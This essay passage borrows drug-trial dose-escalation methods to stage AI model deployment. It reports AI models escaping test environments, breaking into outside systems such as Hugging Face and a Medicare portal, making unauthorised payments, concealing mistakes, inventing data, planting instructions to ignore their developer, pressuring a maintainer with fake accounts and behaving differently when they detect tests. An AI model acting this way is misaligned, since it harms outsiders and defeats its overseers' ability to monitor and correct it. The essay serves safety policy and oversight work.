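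METR runs on donations, though AI companies also give it access to their models and credits to run them. It refuses donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. In August METR reported about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic for money.

Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture doesn't obviously meet that standard if it shares a programme of this size with the company it evaluates. Drug companies also pay the contractors who run their trials, but a regulator then examines the data. Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, what embedded evaluators should see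 or how they should report.

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. But Anthropic may remove non-public information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up the company's own research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

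A British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the full report because the information is commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic's reason for withholding the report is plausible, but outsiders still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

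Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

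METR's later work counts somewhat against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A friendly reviewer might have been reluctant to publish that. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. A drug trial's review group must approve each increase before anyone receives the next dose, whereas METR can publish a warning but can't stop a model's release.

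OpenAI began a similar pilot in November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, so METR's staff cover two competing companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

### How little a clean record shows

Suppose the first group uses a model and nothing bad happens. Let p be the true chance of harm in one use, and n the number of independent uses. The chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

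(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which gives the 3/n rule for large n.

| Independent uses, none harmful | Highest rate of harm still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

Even the last row isn't very reassuring for a popular product. With a hundred million uses a day, a harm that occurs once in a million uses would occur about 100 times a day.

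Three million uses may sound out of reach before release, but employees use models all day. If 5,000 of them each used a model 20 times a day, they would get there in 30 days. The trouble is that these uses aren't independent, because each person tends to ask for the same sort of thing. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If each person contributes m uses, and ρ measures how alike one person's uses are on a scale from 0 to 1, then

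effective number of uses = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is 600. If ρ is 0.1, the three million uses are equivalent to about 49,000 independent ones, and the bound rises from one in a million to about one in 16,000. If each employee did the same thing every time, the month's uses would be equivalent to only 5,000 independent ones. The correction also ignores similarities between employees, and people who work for the same AI company probably share many tasks.

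### Why red-team attempts don't fit the formula

Red-team attempts are deliberately not independent, because testers choose their attacks, learn from each failure and share what works. For example, 100 testers might make ten attempts each, all variations on five known tricks, and fail every time. If the attempts were treated as 1,000 independent draws, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.3%. But if all the variations on a trick succeed or fail together, the testers have made only five draws, and the upper bound on the share of tricks that would work is 45%.

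Even the 45% figure holds only if the testers picked their five tricks at random from all possible ones, but they picked the ones they knew. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. So nobody knows what fraction of the possible attacks a red team has covered. The same problem affects Anthropic's 1,000 hours of bug hunting, for which the 3/n calculation was too generous.

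Red teams are still useful. When a harm is rare because its trigger is rare, testers who seek out the trigger can find the harm far sooner than ordinary users would. Suppose one request in 20,000 is dangerous, and the model's safeguards fail on 2% of those. Ordinary use then produces about one failure per million requests, and a company would need about three million requests for a 95% chance of seeing one. A red team that sends only dangerous requests needs about 150 for the same chance. Toxicologists use similar reasoning when they give animals far more of a drug than any patient will take.

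If logs from earlier models show how common such requests are, the team can estimate a rate for the public by multiplying the 2% by the one in 20,000. This works only for dangers that somebody thought of. If nobody imagined a trigger, 150 attempts at something else provide no information about it, while a large group of ordinary users might stumble on it. Past behaviour is also a poor guide to attackers, who will send many more dangerous requests once they learn that some succeed.

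### Healthy volunteers and loyal employees

Drug trials also start with people who differ from those who will eventually take the drug. The first participants are healthy volunteers, while the patients are often older and take other medicines. Some patients' kidneys clear a drug slowly, so a dose that a volunteer tolerates may build up to a harmful level in their bodies.

Researchers accept this because volunteers and patients share most of their biology. They can measure how the drug moves through a volunteer's body and adjust the dose for patients with poor kidney function, and the later phases enrol patients anyway.

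Employees are a weaker substitute for the public than healthy volunteers are for patients. They are skilled, know how the model tends to fail, and have good reason to want the company to succeed. Few of them will use the model for fraud or take its medical advice at face value. Red teams differ from the public in the opposite direction, since they spend all day trying to make the model misbehave. Combining the two groups doesn't approximate an average user, and there is no measure, like kidney function in drug trials, for converting one group's results into another's.

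The two groups are still useful for different questions. A month of employee use without problems is decent evidence about ordinary faults in work such as programming, but almost no evidence about malicious use. Even at the invented rate used earlier, one attacker per 100,000 people, a group of 5,000 employees would have only about a 5% chance of including one. A red team can show what an attacker might achieve, but not how often ordinary users will be harmed by accident.

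### When internal use is the riskiest exposure

Starting with employees makes sense only if internal use is the mildest exposure, but for a capable agent it may be the most severe. OpenAI employees can use a new model with access to company systems, which no customer needs. If that access is broad, the model might reach security controls, unreleased research or the training of its successor. Testers may also switch off some safeguards to measure what the model can do, as OpenAI did in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that models from several leading companies escaped internal test environments over the summer.

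OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses this danger by requiring safeguards during the development of Critical models, even those the company never plans to release. By November this requirement applied in practice, since EconoTimes reports that both GPT-6.2 models were rated Critical in cybersecurity.

Internal use can also raise the next dose, because employees can use a new model to build its successor. According to White's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of that acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, to the use of AI in research. This differs from a drug trial, where volunteers don't use the drug to design a stronger one. A hidden fault in the first model could affect the second before any customer has seen either.

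Starting inside the company still makes sense where misuse is the main worry. Employees are easier to vet and monitor than the public, and the company can withdraw a model from them without disrupting a customer's business. OpenAI found the faults in its long-running model because it had limited access to a small group and monitored the model's use. If OpenAI had released the model straight to the public, many more people would have encountered those faults, and the company would have had less control over what happened next.

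So internal deployment needs stages of its own. A few employees could act as sentinels, using the model on isolated machines without write access to company systems, before the rest of the staff get it. Anthropic took a step in this direction with one recent model. Johnson reports that the company delayed full internal deployment and limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Permissions should widen more slowly than the number of users, because a hundred employees with a well-confined model may expose fewer outsiders than one employee whose agent can reach the internet.

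## What would count as a dose-limiting toxicity

Starting with a few employees limits the damage from a faulty model only if some result would stop everyone else from getting it. In a cancer trial, the protocol defines that result before the first patient arrives. To count as a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), an event usually has to meet three conditions:

- It is severe enough. Investigators grade side effects on a standard scale from the US National Cancer Institute, on which 1 is mild, 2 moderate, 3 severe, 4 life-threatening and 5 death. Most protocols count events from grade 3 upwards, with listed exceptions such as nausea that ordinary medicine controls.
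- The drug may have caused it. People with advanced cancer fall ill for many reasons, so investigators judge the cause of each event. Protocols commonly count an event unless something else clearly explains it.
- It happens inside the observation window, often the first treatment cycle of three or four weeks.

A dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) can be a symptom or a laboratory result. A patient whose liver enzymes rise to many times the normal level may feel well, but the rise can still count as a DLT because it suggests that the drug is damaging the liver. The AI counterpart of a DLT, a limiting event, can likewise be an incident or a test result.

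### Ability, inclination and harm

A dangerous ability is something a model can do, such as break into a well-defended network. A dangerous inclination is something it tends to do without permission when it gets the chance. A harm is what happens to somebody as a result.

A single incident can involve all of these, which makes them easy to confuse. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that safety experts took the incident as a sign of "critical" cybersecurity ability. It was good evidence of that ability, but a well-sealed test could have revealed it without hurting anyone. The ability also doesn't explain why the models used it against an outsider.

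Ability is a poor choice of dose-limiting toxicity because it may already be the measure of dose. If every gain in hacking skill counted as a toxicity, the trial couldn't show whether more skilled models do more harm. An ability should block the next scaling step only when the safeguards it requires are missing. The other dose-limiting events should be harms, failed safeguards and signs that a model is inclined to act dangerously.

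For harm that a model causes on its own initiative, the parts combine roughly like this:

harmful events = runs × chance the model tries × chance it would succeed × chance the safeguards miss it

Suppose a model tries something dangerous in 20% of runs and would succeed in 5% of its attempts. Its successor tries in 2% of runs but would succeed in half of its attempts. With equally good safeguards, the two models do harm equally often, although the second tries a tenth as often.

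### A severity scale for AI incidents

Existing legal definitions mostly describe the severe end of the scale. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice, which AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds reporting deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives two: five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm.

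California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Most categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. One category requires no harm and applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers have 15 days to report an incident under SB 53 and 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act. These reporting rules don't specify when a company should stop escalating.

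Milder events can fall outside all of these definitions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents made about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. The Next Web points out that this was not clearly a security breach or a serious harm. OpenAI did not disclose it at the time.

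A usable scale would therefore need lower grades as well. The one below takes its top two grades from the European and Californian definitions.

| Grade | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model broke a limit, but the effects stayed inside the developer's systems and staff could reverse them | Agents swapped answers in training when they should have worked separately |
| 2 | The effects reached outsiders but were minor and repairable | The posts on the German wiki |
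| 3 | The model entered or changed an outsider's systems without permission, or took private data | The Hugging Face break-in |
| 4 | Someone died or suffered serious injury, or critical infrastructure suffered serious and irreversible disruption | None among the cases discussed here |
| 5 | More than 50 people died or suffered serious injury, or damage exceeded $1 billion | None among the cases discussed here |

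OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its models by mid-October 2026. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the newest four, two of which OpenAI marked "critical". In one, a model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In the other, a model looking up public data gained access to live systems and changed them. Both would be grade 3 if the systems belonged to outsiders. A third model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it. This is probably grade 2 because the loss was repairable.

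Most of the six cases in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) would be grade 1 or 2. Models concealed mistakes, invented missing data, or uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. In one case, an unreleased model put instructions to ignore its developer's messages into summaries it wrote for its own later use. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Nobody was harmed, so this is grade 1, but it is stronger evidence of a dangerous inclination than 17,000 posts on a disused wiki. Reviewers could therefore record two grades for each event, one for the harm it did and one for the worst harm it could plausibly have led to.

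### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models obtained limited private data from Hugging Face but did not affect OpenAI's customers. The break-in was grade 3 on the scale above.

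The first warning sign came on 12 May, two months before the break-in, when the models broke the limits of their test environment. They did so more seriously on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. On 4 July the models caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day, made repairs and resumed cybersecurity testing. The break-in began on 11 July, and a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and stop the tests.

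Each warning was only grade 1, so a rule that counted grade 3 events would have let testing continue until the break-in. In cancer trials that use the accelerated titration designs of Simon and colleagues, a second patient with moderate side effects ends the fast phase of escalation, even if nobody has had a DLT. A similar rule for models that break out of their test environment could have slowed OpenAI's tests in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in.

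Such a rule would also cause false alarms. Models often cheat on tests in trivial ways, such as looking up an answer, and a developer that slowed down for every shortcut would get little testing done. The rule should cover attempts to leave the test environment or gain extra access, and ignore ordinary cheating. If the rule had listed those events in advance, the staff who saw them in May would not have had to judge how serious they were. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of what their colleagues had seen.

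OpenAI paused some training in August, as ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports. For OpenAI's most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Model, safeguard, user or test set-up

Someone has to decide what caused each recorded event. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the July test, and the models exploited flaws in the test environment. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the same kind of misbehaviour could become more than 100 times rarer when a model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

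The test set-up therefore mattered. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. They also quote Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, who blamed both weak controls and unexpectedly fast progress in capability. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents* treats the break-in as a failure of both alignment and containment. Alignment means that a model does what its developers and users intend, and containment means that it can't escape even if it is misaligned.

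OpenAI finished its repairs on 8 July, and the models regained internet access the same day. If one faulty barrier had been the only cause, fixing it should have ended the problem. This suggests that the models' inclination was a large part of the cause. The blogger thezvi makes a related argument about a different OpenAI model in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. He welcomes better monitoring but rejects it as a lasting solution for models that keep trying to get around their restrictions.

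Sometimes the user is responsible for the harm. A model that helps a criminal because its filters failed may be following instructions, so retraining it to follow them would not help. Automated monitors can't always distinguish a user's misuse from a model's disobedience. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells developers that a flag doesn't establish that the user broke a rule or that the agent disobeyed.

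Staff can decide to halt before they know what caused an event, although they need to know the cause to choose a remedy. A trial counts an event when the drug is a possible cause, and an AI developer could adopt the same rule. An event would then count against the next step unless the developer could show that its cause would be absent from that step. For example, an event caused by weak safeguards in a test could be excluded if the next step used strong safeguards, but not if it was another test with weak ones.

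### Near misses

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in July while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst instance, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, but AISI (2026) called it serious.

A DLT is something that has happened to a patient, so a trial has no category for a reaction that almost occurred. AI developers need such a category, and the 2025 reporting framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has one. It distinguishes AI incidents, which cause harm, from AI hazards, which plausibly could.

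How much a near miss should count depends on what prevented the harm. If a planned safeguard stopped the model, the event is partly good news because the safeguard worked, but if luck or an alert stranger stopped it, the event should count as if the harm had occurred. In this case, AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so nothing in the test's design kept the model away from the maintainer. The event did no actual damage, but its potential grade was at least 3.

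### Events that surface late

Forlini describes four cases from June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. One was the cryptocurrency payment, which a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family made on 26 June, the day OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to its first partners. By the time OpenAI discovered the payment, the planned two-week preview was long over. A rule should therefore assign each event to the step at which it occurred and reopen the decision that followed.

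Missing an event in AI training can also make the next one more likely, whereas overlooking one patient's rash in a drug trial doesn't make the next patient more likely to get one. Models learn in training from automated graders, and in the hospital data case a grader marked some of the misbehaving model's answers as correct. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who explains that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating, and the model cheats more.

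### Harms that a developer can patch

If a drug damages patients' livers, investigators can lower the dose or stop treatment, but they can't edit the molecule and carry on with the same trial. AI developers, by contrast, change their products all the time. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can do when a released model proves dangerous: block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, forbid risky uses or shut the model down. These measures require the developer to control access to the model, so they don't work once its weights are published.

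A patch can remove a harm within hours, so it seems unreasonable to let a repaired fault block the next step forever. But if every patch resets the failure count to zero, no fault will ever block a step. Suppose a model has 100 separate faults, each of which causes a failure once in 10,000 runs, so the model fails about once in 100 runs. If the developer fixes one fault and resets the count, 99% of the risk remains.

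It would be better to keep counting a patched event as a dose-limiting toxicity until testers have repeated the original test and tried variations on it. The developer should also keep count of similar faults, including those it has fixed. Ten patches for the same kind of misbehaviour suggest that the developer is treating symptoms rather than the cause, though ten unrelated patches may be routine maintenance.

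### What rate of limiting events is tolerable?

Cancer trials often aim for a DLT rate between 20% and 33%, and the rate in the AISI test happened to fall in that range. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 35%. If 21% were the true rate and each of these runs counted as a DLT, a trial using the 3+3 rule would move to a higher dose about 69% of the time.

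Almost nobody would accept that result, because the oncology target is meant for patients who accept a 25% risk of serious harm in the hope of benefiting from the drug. The software maintainer didn't agree to any risk and stood to gain nothing. For events that affect outsiders, the rule for healthy volunteers, which stops a trial after one serious reaction, is more suitable. A rate of 20% might still be acceptable for grade 1 events in a sealed environment, where the purpose is to find faults.

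The only acceptable number of catastrophes is zero, but no test can establish a rate of zero, and waiting for the first catastrophe would defeat the purpose. The limit has to apply to milder events that could lead to a catastrophe. Suppose one break-in in 10,000 would turn into a catastrophe, and society accepts a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year. Society could then tolerate only one break-in per century on average. The real share of break-ins that would turn into catastrophes is unknown, and it probably rises as models become more capable.

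A strict limit also gives developers a reason to monitor their models less. A company that monitors closely will find more events than a careless competitor and will have to stop more often. OpenAI published 19 cases without the number of runs that produced them, so readers can't calculate a rate. A longer list next year could mean worse behaviour or better detection. Regulators could reduce the incentive to monitor less by imposing a longer halt for events that outsiders discover than for those a company finds and reports promptly.

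### Why a clean test can mislead

The absence of limiting events is reassuring only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Models have also become better at recognising tests.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures, in which awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed behaviour, or even in which direction.

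Without that estimate, test results could greatly understate misbehaviour in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of test runs and suspects a test in 90% of them. If the suspicion has no effect, the misbehaviour rate in ordinary use may also be about 3%. If the suspicion prevents all misbehaviour, every failure came from the other 10% of runs, and the model misbehaves in 30% of runs where it doesn't suspect a test.

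A model's suspicion that a setting is fake can also make its behaviour look worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated people. Its justifications were invalid, and it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in models from other companies and recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes the setting is fake. In a dose-escalation trial, this would mean still counting the event.

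Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It still argues that severe hidden misalignment across its models' behaviour is very unlikely, based partly on experience with earlier models and partly on Anthropic's own alignment assessment. The report also concedes that models might have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, and that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale.

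If such a sudden change occurs, a clean record with earlier models is weak evidence about the next one, as it is when an agent gains new permissions.

But newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests, which gives some hope that dangerous inclinations don't have to grow with each new model.

The cause of the improvement is less certain. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. Records of real work inside the company could help settle this, because if training explains the improvement, misbehaviour should have fallen about as sharply in ordinary use as in the tests.

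## How long to observe before the next step

Records of ordinary use take time to build up, and some harms don't appear in them for months. A developer that wants to rely on such records has to decide how long to collect them before it moves to a more powerful system, just as drug researchers decide how long to observe patients at each dose before raising it.

### How trials choose a window

Researchers base the waiting time on when they expect harm to appear and on the drug's half-life, the time the body needs to clear half of it. After five half-lives about 3% is left, so a drug with a half-life of ten hours is almost gone after about two days. Its effects may last longer. If a drug blocks an enzyme, the European Medicines Agency asks for monitoring to continue until the enzyme is working acceptably again.

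The gap between a sentinel and the rest of the cohort usually lasts hours or days. *TRUE-1*, a trial of a snakebite treatment in healthy Kenyan adults, planned at least 24 hours in its second cohort and 72 hours in the next two. Gaps between cohorts are longer. *A phase 1, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, dose escalation study* tested SHR-1905, a long-acting drug. Investigators watched the sentinels for 48 hours and waited at least 15 days before raising the dose. When the drug proved to have a longer half-life, they extended follow-up from 113 days to 253. They could therefore decide on the next dose after about two weeks while still watching earlier volunteers for eight months.

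In cancer trials, the usual window for dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) is the first treatment cycle. It lasts about 28 days according to *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents*, and the trials in *Creatinine Clearance Is Associated with Toxicity from Molecularly Targeted Agents* used cycles of 21 to 35 days. A month worked well for chemotherapy, which tends to do its damage early, but works less well for newer drugs. Among 576 melanoma patients who took the immunotherapy nivolumab, the median time to a side effect ranged from 5 weeks for skin problems to 15 weeks for kidney problems. In *Delayed adverse events in phase I trials*, 7 of 17 DLTs came after the first cycle. *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* describes a trial in which fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that killed five patients, looked promising for the first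 eight weeks.

### What sets the pace of AI harms

AI harms have no half-life to measure, because they depend on several processes that run at different speeds.

Finding ways to misuse a model depends more on effort than on time. Suppose that finding a reliable jailbreak takes 100,000 hours of attempts on average. A closed group of testers spending 100 hours a day would need about 1,000 days, while members of the public spending 10,000 hours a day would need about ten. So a month in which trusted testers find no jailbreak may be equivalent to less than a day of public release.

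People rely on an AI agent more as they get used to it. In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, people let the agent act without approving each step about twice as often once they had used it for around 750 sessions. At three sessions a day, that takes 250 days. After 14 days a user has had only 42 sessions and is probably still checking the agent's work, so an observer would see few of the accidents that happen once people stop checking.

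Tools also take time to spread. In October 2026, the best downloadable model was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. If criminals prefer models that no company can switch off, some attacks may begin half a year after a closed model first shows the necessary skill. By then, the closed model's developer will have made several more release decisions.

Finally, a harm can't affect a decision until somebody discovers it and tells the people who decide. That delay was measured in an Australian case.

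### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from a government institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

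| Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team had documented the breach | 54 or fewer |
| OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| The agency confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |
| The prime minister's office and other government bodies learned of it | 92 |

The breach took about an hour, so nearly all of this delay came from detection and reporting. A review that closed after 14 or 28 days would have recorded no incident. After 60 days, OpenAI would have known about the breach but the Australian agency would not, and after 90 days both would have known.

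Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face break-in. Without that unrelated incident, the search might have started later or not at all. OpenAI then delayed notifying the agency because it wanted to finish investigating, and it has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its staff had documented the breach by 12 August at the latest, and if OpenAI had emailed the agency that day, the agency would have known 29 days earlier. A developer can shorten this kind of delay through better monitoring and prompt disclosure, whereas closer observation can't shorten a drug's half-life.

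We can't estimate the typical delay precisely from one case. If delays follow the exponential pattern described below, a single observation of 83 days is compatible with a true average from about three weeks to nine years, at the 95% confidence level. Known cases also make the typical delay look shorter than it is, because an incident that takes two years to surface can't yet be on any list of 2026 incidents.

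### What a window catches

Let m be the average time from exposure until a harm becomes known, and T the length of the observation window. The simplest assumption is that a harm still hidden today has the same chance of surfacing tomorrow as it had yesterday. Waiting times are then exponential, and

share of harms caught = 1 − e^(−T/m)

With an average of 60 days, a 14-day window catches 1 − e^(−14/60), or 21%. The table gives the share for other averages and windows.

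| Average time to surface | 14-day window | 28-day window | 90-day window | 180-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 86% | 98% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 30 days | 37% | 61% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 60 days | 21% | 37% | 78% | 95% |
| 180 days | 7% | 14% | 39% | 63% |
| 365 days | 4% | 7% | 22% | 39% |

To catch 95% of harms, the observation window has to be about three times as long as harms take to surface on average. A month is therefore long enough for harms that surface within a week or so, but it would catch few of those that take a year.

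Finding no harm is also weaker evidence of safety when the window is short. Suppose 1,000 people use a model for 14 days and no harm surfaces. By the 3/n rule, the rate of harms that surface in that time is probably below 0.3%. If only 21% of all harms surface that early, the full rate could still be about 1.4%.

The exponential pattern overstates how much short windows detect, because it assumes a harm is most likely to surface on the first day. Many slow harms need time to develop first. Suppose no harm can surface for 30 days, and the remaining delay averages another 30. The overall average is still 60 days, but no harm now surfaces within a window of 14 or 28 days.

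### When more users help

Rare harms show up sooner when a system has more users. If a fault occurs once in ten million days of use, a developer with 100,000 users needs about 300 days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, while a developer with ten million users needs about three days.

Adding users doesn't help detect a harm that takes at least 90 days of use to develop. Fourteen days after a model is released to ten million people, none of them has used it for more than 14 days, so the harm hasn't yet appeared in any of them.

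Slow harms with a few early cases fall in between. Suppose 1% of users will eventually suffer some harm, after a year on average. In 14 days, 1,000 users would probably produce no cases, whereas 100,000 would produce about 38, enough for an attentive developer to notice. But 1,000 of the 100,000 will eventually suffer the harm unless stopping use prevents it. The larger group gives an earlier warning because many more people are exposed, so a developer shouldn't treat wide release as a harmless substitute for waiting.

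### Counting people who are still under observation

Long windows make trials slow. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Yin, Mander and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trial with a 28-day window that enrols one patient a week. When the fifth patient arrives, three of the first four may still be under observation. The investigators can make the fifth patient wait, or they can ignore the unfinished results and risk choosing too high a dose.

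The time-to-event continual reassessment method avoids both. The basic continual reassessment method fits a curve relating dose to the probability of a DLT, and investigators use the curve to choose each dose. The time-to-event version also counts patients who are partway through the window. van Werkhoven, Hinsley and colleagues (2020), in *Practicalities in running early-phase trials using the time-to-event continual reassessment method*, give the usual weight for a patient with no DLT so far:

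weight = time observed / full window

A patient's weight, w, is the fraction of the window they have completed, or 1 as soon as they have a DLT. If F is the probability of a DLT over the full window at the patient's dose, and DLTs are equally likely at any point in the window, then the probability of a DLT within the fraction w is wF. Statisticians therefore multiply together a factor of 1 − wF for each patient without a DLT and F for each patient with one. They combine this product with their earlier estimates to find the best-fitting curve.

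If F is 30%, a patient has a 90% chance of getting through the first third of the window unharmed, compared with 70% for the whole window, so a clean first third is only weak evidence that the dose is safe. In a trial with an 84-day window, six patients without a DLT might have been observed for 14, 28, 42, 56, 70 and 84 days. Their weights add up to 3.5, so they count as roughly three and a half patients, rather than as six or as only the one who has finished the window.

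This method can make a trial much shorter. Yin and colleagues reanalysed a pancreatic cancer trial that used it and lasted 75 weeks. If the investigators had waited for complete follow-up each time, the trial would have taken 162 weeks with the same number of patients.

Adding up partial observations can mislead investigators. The pancreatic trial required two patients to complete nine weeks before anyone received a higher dose, yet the fifth patient received one when only the first had completed nine weeks. Yin and colleagues suggest that the investigators may have accepted 18 weeks of combined follow-up instead. But observing 18 patients for one week each also gives 18 weeks, and it would not reveal a harm that takes two months to appear. Many trials therefore also require a minimum amount of follow-up. In CHARIOT, an oesophageal cancer trial with a 24-week window, the first three patients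 must complete the window before any dose increase.

The weights should also match the expected timing of harm. In the head and neck cancer trial described in *Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders*, a patient without a DLT counts for 60% after 8 weeks, 80% after 12 and 100% only after a year. Those weights suit harms that mostly come early, and the early weeks should count for much less if most harms come late.

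### Overlapping model releases

AI developers rarely finish observing one model before they release another. In autumn 2026, Google released four models in seven weeks, ending with Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. The testing company Artificial Analysis described this pace in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. By that day, the public had used Gemini 4 Argon for 36 days and Gemini 4 Carbon for eight. If each model's record were weighted in the usual way, by the share of a 90-day window completed, Argon's would count as 40% of a full observation and Carbon's as 9%.

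With those weights, a reviewer would no longer have to choose between "no problems so far" and "too early to tell". Whether Google should have waited depends on what the missing results could have changed. Van Werkhoven and colleagues suggest imagining first that every patient still under observation has a DLT, and then that none does. If investigators would choose the same dose in both cases, they gain nothing by pausing.

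Whether unfinished observations can change a developer's decision depends on how serious the events are. If the developer tolerates some rate of minor, repairable incidents, a few unfinished observations often can't change the decision, so the releases can overlap. If one serious break-in would block the next release, unfinished observations can always change the decision. Giving them partial weight then doesn't remove the need to wait, and the developer has to choose an observation window and wait for it to end.

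Overlapping releases also make it harder to trace a slow harm. In most trials, each patient's record shows one dose, but AI users move between models. If they all switched to Google's newest model whenever one appeared, about every 16 days, nobody would use a single model for 90 days. Their reliance on AI would still grow, and an accident caused by months of habit would be attributed to whichever model they were using at the time. Developers could address this by following the same users across models as well as each model. The European Medicines Agency allows the single-dose and repeated-dose parts of a trial to overlap only with a scientific justification and a review of the available data before repeated dosing starts.

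### Calendar triggers

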